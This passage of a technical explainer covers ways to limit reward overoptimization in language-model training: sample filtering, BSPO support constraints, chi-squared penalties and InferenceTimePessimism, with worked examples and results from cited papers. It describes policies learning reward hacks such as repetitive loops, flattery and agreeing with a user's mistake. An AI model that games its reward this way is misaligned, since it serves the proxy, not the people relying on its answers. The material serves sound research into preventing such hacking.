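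These calculations assume that the trained model exactly matches the selected distribution. A model trained repeatedly on a few examples per prompt can move farther than the limit allows. The pipeline in *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) collects samples from a model trained by reinforcement learning, then uses them to train a fresh copy of the model from before that training, so that it doesn't carry over all the changes reinforcement learning made. The fresh copy still learns any hacks that the selected samples contain.

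Retraining the reward model between rounds on new human comparisons could slow overoptimization. Under Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning, doing this over k equal stages would add βd log k to the gold reward, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy and β is one of the curve's coefficients. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same and that the stages' distances sum to d, and Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction.

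### Less variety and false positives

Training on selected samples can make a model more reliable at what it already does without helping it find new solutions. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, tested this on programming problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. They trained the model on its correct solutions from four attempts per problem. On similar test problems, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt rose from 0.5% to 0.7%, but the chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts fell from 21.9% to 19.8%. When the training solutions came from 64 attempts per problem, these rates were 1.0% and 21.5%. On two other benchmarks, however, the average success rate over 64 attempts stayed the same or rose slightly.

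The filter preserves the relative frequencies of correct approaches, so the training data mostly contain approaches the model already favors. Gurung and colleagues instead had the model plan several distinct approaches and then write a solution for each. Training on the correct solutions raised the success rate over 64 attempts to about 30%. Training only on incorrect solutions from this procedure still gave 26% to 29%, which was higher than ordinary training on correct solutions. The problems tested were at the edge of the model's ability, where varied attempts are especially valuable.

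A filter can also narrow a model's behavior by selecting for a feature it was not meant to target. *CacheRL* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, kept the 673 of 1,527 examples whose answers GPT-5 scored at least 3 out of 5. These examples averaged 1.5 tool calls, compared with 8.1 in the original training data. Training on them alone reduced the rate of tool use from 83% to 52%. An earlier filter had excluded examples with more than five calls, so the quality score was probably not the only cause. Combining the selected examples with the original data restored varied tool use and kept the improvement in answer quality.

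False positives make up the largest share of accepted answers on hard problems. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones. If the model solves a problem half the time, about 2% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, about 66% are wrong. Keeping only one or two accepted answers per problem stops easy problems from dominating the data, but it also gives more weight to the unreliable answers from hard problems.

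A correct answer can also come with bad reasoning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* uses a language-model critic to reject incoherent or repetitive reasoning, and favors prompts for which the model's samples agree on the answer. Agreement makes a lucky guess less likely, but it cannot reveal a mistake the model makes consistently. Favoring these prompts also shifts the training data toward those the model already answers reliably.

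## Support constraints and chi-squared penalties

A hand-written filter rejects only the faults its author anticipated, and a policy can make a rare hack common while incurring only a small KL penalty. Support constraints and chi-squared penalties are intermediate between these two methods. A support constraint excludes outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data, because the reward model's scores for them are little better than guesses. A chi-squared penalty replaces KL divergence with a measure that rises much faster when the policy makes an output far more probable than the reference model does, so rare hacks tend to stay rare.

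### Matching a distribution or staying within its support

Support constraints come from offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a fixed record of past actions and cannot try new ones (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022, *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*). The policy that produced the record is called the behavior policy. Value estimates are unreliable for actions missing from the record, and a policy that maximizes those estimates favors actions whose values are overestimated. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) give an example with a simulated running robot. The estimated values were large and positive, but the actual returns were negative, and more data did not close the gap.

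Kumar and colleagues propose a support constraint, under which the learned policy avoids any action whose probability under the behavior policy is below a threshold and chooses freely among the rest. They consider it too restrictive to keep the learned policy's probabilities close to the behavior policy's. If the behavior policy acted almost at random, a policy that matches it will too, even when the data show which actions work. For example, if ten actions are equally common in the data, always taking the best one requires 2.3 nats of KL divergence but satisfies the support constraint.

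Raising the threshold excludes more actions whose values are poorly known, but it may also exclude the best actions. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this on a small grid where the goal is in the bottom-left corner but the recorded behavior mostly leads to the bottom-right. Copying that behavior leads to the wrong corner. With no constraint, errors from rarely visited squares spread through all the value estimates. Allowing only well-supported moves contains those errors with little loss in performance.

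A support constraint is a hard filter whose pass set comes from data. In the four-response example, each hack has a probability of 0.0001 under the reference. A cutoff of 0.001 excludes both hacks, so even without a penalty the policy always gives the good response. A cutoff of 0.00001 excludes neither, and the policy always hacks. Real responses are so long that any particular one has a tiny probability, so a practical test has to work token by token instead of applying a cutoff to the whole response.

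### Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization

Dai, Chen and colleagues apply this idea to language models in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. Their method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), extends PPO. PPO trains a second model, the critic, to estimate the reward that a partial response will eventually earn. BSPO works as follows:

1. The reward model gets two output layers. One scores responses, and the other learns to predict the next token in the reward model's own training data.
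2. During reinforcement learning, the second layer gives a probability for every token the policy generates. A token counts as unsupported if this probability is 0.0001 or less.
3. When a partial response ends in an unsupported token, the critic learns to give it a value of −15, which is below any value a supported response could have.
4. The policy updates on the critic's estimates, so tokens that lead to unsupported text become less probable.

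Moving probability among supported tokens incurs no penalty, however far the policy moves from its starting point. The researchers proved that, in an idealized version where only tokens with a probability of exactly zero are unsupported, the policy's proxy reward keeps improving until it is the highest achievable using only supported tokens. The proof offers no protection against errors in that reward among supported tokens.

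The method assumes that the reward model is less accurate on unsupported text. To check this, Dai and colleagues paired each response that a policy produced during ordinary PPO training with the initial model's response to the same prompt, and tested whether the proxy reward model preferred the same one as a larger gold model. In one run, the two reward models agreed on 75.9% of pairs with supported responses and 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. The figures were 71.6% and 62.3% in a second run, and 74.8% and 59.0% in a third. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on, so part of the gap may reflect how long the policy had been optimizing against the proxy.

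The main experiments used a gold model with 8 billion parameters, three proxies with 774 million to 2.7 billion, and a policy with 7 billion. The researchers compared BSPO with PPO, PPO with a KL penalty, a method that caps the proxy reward, and two methods that combine four reward models. BSPO reached the highest gold reward with every proxy, and its gold reward rose throughout training. Most of the other methods overoptimized, and the number of unsupported tokens per response rose sharply as they did.

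Dai and colleagues also ran the KL penalty at several strengths. The gold reward rose consistently only while the policy stayed close to its starting point, and overoptimization began at KL divergences where BSPO was still improving. They attribute this to a poor match between a limit on distance and the region where the reward model is reliable. A loose limit allows outputs that the reward model scores unreliably, while a tight limit excludes many outputs that it scores reliably.

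These results depend on a gold model standing in for people, whose judgments are less consistent, so the researchers ran another test with GPT-4o as the judge. After 158 training steps, the BSPO policy won 61.5% of comparisons with the initial model, a policy trained on the lowest score from several reward models won 51.8%, and the PPO policy won 46.8%, down from 50.8% at step 79. This test did not include a KL penalty.

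The threshold of 0.0001 is also a compromise, because the layer that predicts tokens is a neural network and never outputs exactly zero. Thresholds from 0.000001 to 0.0001 all worked well. Performance improved more slowly at 0.001, possibly because the test rejected good tokens, and at 0.0000001, possibly because it missed bad ones.

### The chi-squared penalty

A chi-squared penalty needs no threshold. The chi-squared divergence is the average squared deviation of the probability ratio from 1, taken over the reference policy's outputs:

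χ²(π‖π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y) (π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)².

The penalized objective is

E[r(y)] − (β/2) χ²(π‖π_ref).

To find the best policy, write w(y) for the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). Adding a little probability to response y raises the average reward at the rate r(y) and the penalty at the rate β(w(y) − 1). At the optimum, the difference between these rates must be the same for every response the policy uses, because otherwise shifting probability from one response to another would improve the objective. Calling this common value μ gives r(y) − β(w(y) − 1) = μ. With λ = μ − β, this becomes w(y) = (r(y) − λ)/β. For a response with a reward below λ, the formula would give a negative probability, so the best the policy can do is never produce it. The optimum is therefore

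π(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β),

with λ set so that the probabilities sum to one. If no response drops out, the ratio is simply 1 + (r(y) − r̄)/β, where r̄ is the reference policy's average reward.

Under a chi-squared penalty, a response's weight grows linearly with its reward, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. At β = 0.1, the chi-squared penalty makes a response that scores 1 point above average 11 times as probable and one that scores 2 points above average 21 times as probable. Under a KL penalty, the second point alone would multiply the response's weight by about 22,000.

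The table applies the formula to the four-response example. The columns for responses give percentages of the policy's output.

| Constraint | Ordinary | Good | Both hacks | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 2 | 83.7 | 15.3 | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| Chi-squared, β = 1 | 80.9 | 18.9 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.1 | 0 | 98.4 | 1.6 | 0.97 |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.01 | 0 | 85.8 | 14.2 | 0.72 |
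| Chi-squared, β = 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 100 | −1.00 |

The same β has different effects under the two penalties, so they should be compared at their best settings. In this example, the average true reward never exceeds 0.144 with a KL penalty at any β, but reaches 0.97 with a chi-squared penalty. The hacks score eight times as much as the good response, so under the chi-squared penalty with β = 0.1 their weight grows about eight times as much, but the good response is 499 times as common as the two hacks combined under the reference. The hacks still take over if β is small enough.

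At β = 0.1, the ordinary response gets zero probability, so a chi-squared penalty can act partly as a filter on low-reward responses. This is harmful if the reward model underrates a useful kind of answer. Adding a KL penalty prevents this filtering because it keeps every probability above zero.

The difference is extreme for very rare outputs. Suppose again that a policy raises a one-in-a-million hack to half its output. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty is 0.62 points of reward, while the chi-squared penalty is about 12,500. For the hack to become that common under the chi-squared penalty, its reward would have to exceed that of other outputs by about 50,000 points, compared with 1.38 under the KL penalty.

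The chi-squared penalty also limits rare improvements. If the reference solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and a correct solution earns 1 point more than a failure, β must fall to 0.0002 before correct solutions make up half the output. At that β, a one-in-a-million hack that scores 8 points would make up only about 4%. Under a KL penalty weak enough to make correct solutions this common without the hack, the hack would make up virtually all the output.

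The penalty also protects against most heavy-tailed rewards. In the earlier example with a 1/t³ tail, the policy that gained 10 points with almost no KL divergence has a chi-squared divergence of about a million. This protection fails only if the reward has infinite variance under the reference policy.

### Why the chi-squared divergence tracks reward error

There is also a theoretical reason to prefer this divergence. Let ε again be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's outputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error on another policy's outputs is at most

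ε √(1 + χ²).

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) builds on a bound of this kind. KL divergence gives no comparable guarantee. Suppose a reward model is off by 10 points on one output in a million and correct on the rest, so that its root-mean-square error ε is 0.01. A policy that produces the misjudged output 10% of the time has an average error of 1 point, a hundred times ε. Its KL divergence is only about 1.06 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is about 10,000.

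They turned this into a small change to direct preference optimization, replacing the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. This amounts to using a chi-squared and a KL penalty together. In their analysis, the number of comparisons needed to compete with a good policy depends on how well the reference covers that policy's answers. With standard direct preference optimization, the number can depend on how well the reference covers the policy it covers worst, among all those the model could represent.

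Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reached the same penalty from a different starting point. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation ρ on the reference policy's behavior. With both gains in standard deviations, they proved that

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)) / ρ.

If the correlation between the proxy and true rewards is 0.8 and the chi-squared divergence is 1, the true reward is certain to improve when the proxy reward rises by more than 0.6 standard deviations. At a correlation of 0.5, the proxy reward has to rise by more than 0.87 standard deviations. It cannot rise by more than 1 standard deviation at that divergence, so a weak correlation guarantees improvement only for a narrow range of proxy gains. Designers also rarely know the correlation, since they cannot measure the true reward directly.

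In their language-model experiment, a larger reward model supplied the true reward. Training without a penalty lowered the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16. The best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94 (medians of five runs each). The difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs, which was 0.27. The chi-squared runs were more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.07, and the chi-squared penalty worked well over a wider range of strengths. The researchers chose the best strengths using the true reward, which a developer could not see.

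For an agent that acts over many steps, what the penalty compares can matter more than which divergence it uses. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a simulated insulin controller whose proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Each decision looked close to the reference policy's, but small changes to each dose added up to dangerous glucose levels. Under either divergence, penalizing differences in individual decisions failed to improve on the reference policy, while penalizing differences in the situations and actions the controller encountered over time worked well. The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot's single response, but the researchers expect them to give different results for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

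### InferenceTimePessimism

The chi-squared optimum is also easy to sample from without training. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, the paper that proved the limits of best-of-n, Huang and colleagues do this with an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. For each prompt, the algorithm follows these steps:

1. Draw n responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the λ for which max(0, (r − λ)/β) averages 1 over the samples.
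3. Give each response the weight max(0, (r − λ)/β), and divide by M, the weight that the highest possible reward would receive.
4. Go through a set of n samples and accept each with a probability equal to this fraction. Return the first one accepted.
5. If the algorithm accepts none, return one more sample from the reference policy.

Suppose four sampled responses score 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0, the maximum reward is 1, and β is 0.5. Then λ is −0.1, and the weights are 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 2.2. The acceptance probabilities are about 9%, 27%, 45% and 100%. Best-of-n would always return the response that scores 1.0.

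Under the chi-squared penalty, β limits how much more probable a rare response can become, whereas in best-of-n the limit depends on n. If rewards lie between 0 and R, no response becomes more than about 1 + R/β times as probable as under the reference, whatever the value of n. Because of this bound, a few dozen samples are usually enough when R = 1 and β = 0.05, whereas sampling from the exponential tilt in the same way could take around e²⁰, or 485 million.

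Let C be 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of a good comparison policy from the reference. Once n is large enough for the chosen β, the algorithm's shortfall in true reward against that policy is at most a constant times

ε√C + βC + ε²/β.

The second term is the performance lost to caution, and the third is the performance lost by trusting a faulty reward model. Setting β to ε/√C balances them and makes the whole bound proportional to ε√C, which no algorithm can improve on in general except by a constant factor. The bound does not depend on n, so extra samples cannot push performance below it, but performance that starts out better than the bound can still decline as n grows. In practice, developers have to tune β because they know neither ε nor C.

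Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on GSM8K with n = 8,192. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the reference policy, with the reward models in order of size.

| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-n | Phi-3-Mini, pessimistic | Mistral-7B, best-of-n | Mistral-7B, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | −5.6 | +0.9 | −12.1 | +4.2 |
| Gemma | +4.1 | +5.6 | +22.5 | +25.4 |
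| Llama | +12.1 | +12.0 | +58.3 | +57.3 |
| ArmoRM | +13.1 | +12.4 | +63.7 | +53.2 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-n made both policies worse and the pessimistic algorithm did not, though its gain for Phi-3-Mini was within the margin of error. With the strongest reward model, Mistral-7B scored about ten points lower under the pessimistic algorithm than under best-of-n. The comparison favors the pessimistic algorithm, because the researchers chose its best β for each case but fixed n for best-of-n. When they also tuned n, the two methods performed similarly. They suspect this is because answers on these tasks are either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal in that case.

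### When the learned boundary is wrong

A support test is limited by the data it learns from. If the reward model's training data contain flattering or padded answers, those answers count as supported, so BSPO leaves their scores unchanged. In Dai and colleagues' test, the reward model misjudged about a quarter of the pairs even on supported responses. They also warn that some training prompts may be so unlike the reward model's data that no response to them is reliably supported.

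A policy can also choose tokens with probabilities just above the threshold. In a string of twenty tokens with a probability of 0.001 each, every token counts as supported, but the whole string has a probability of 10^−60. If the reference gives the same probabilities, a policy that always produced this string would have a KL divergence of about 138 nats from the reference. BSPO's algorithm has an optional KL penalty that would discourage this.

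The token-level test catches gibberish that padding would hide from a perplexity filter. A token at 12 nats has a probability of about 0.000006, well below BSPO's threshold. Repetition is harder to catch, because language models assign such high probability to tokens in a loop that they will probably count as supported. Dai and colleagues did not test this directly, although BSPO's responses stayed moderate in length.

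A chi-squared penalty has no cutoff to set wrongly, but it protects only against outputs that are rare under the reference. Shapira and colleagues estimate that flattery increases by p(1 − p)Δ/β under a strong KL penalty. Under a chi-squared penalty, this formula is exact as long as no response's probability falls to zero. In the earlier example, agreement with a user's mistake rose from 30% to 60% under a KL penalty at β = 0.1. With a chi-squared penalty at the same β, it still rises to 56%. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) raises the same objection to divergence penalties in general. They get close to the best true reward only if the reference policy or proxy reward is good enough, and weakening them allows exploitation again. The paper therefore argues for correcting the reward itself.

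A hand-written rule is most useful for faults that the reference already produces and a program can recognize. Suppose 1% of the reference's responses are loops, which score 8 as before, and about 10% are still the good response. With a chi-squared penalty at β = 0.1, the optimized model's output is 73% loops and 27% the good response. Adding an n-gram filter that catches the loops raises the good response to 99.8%.
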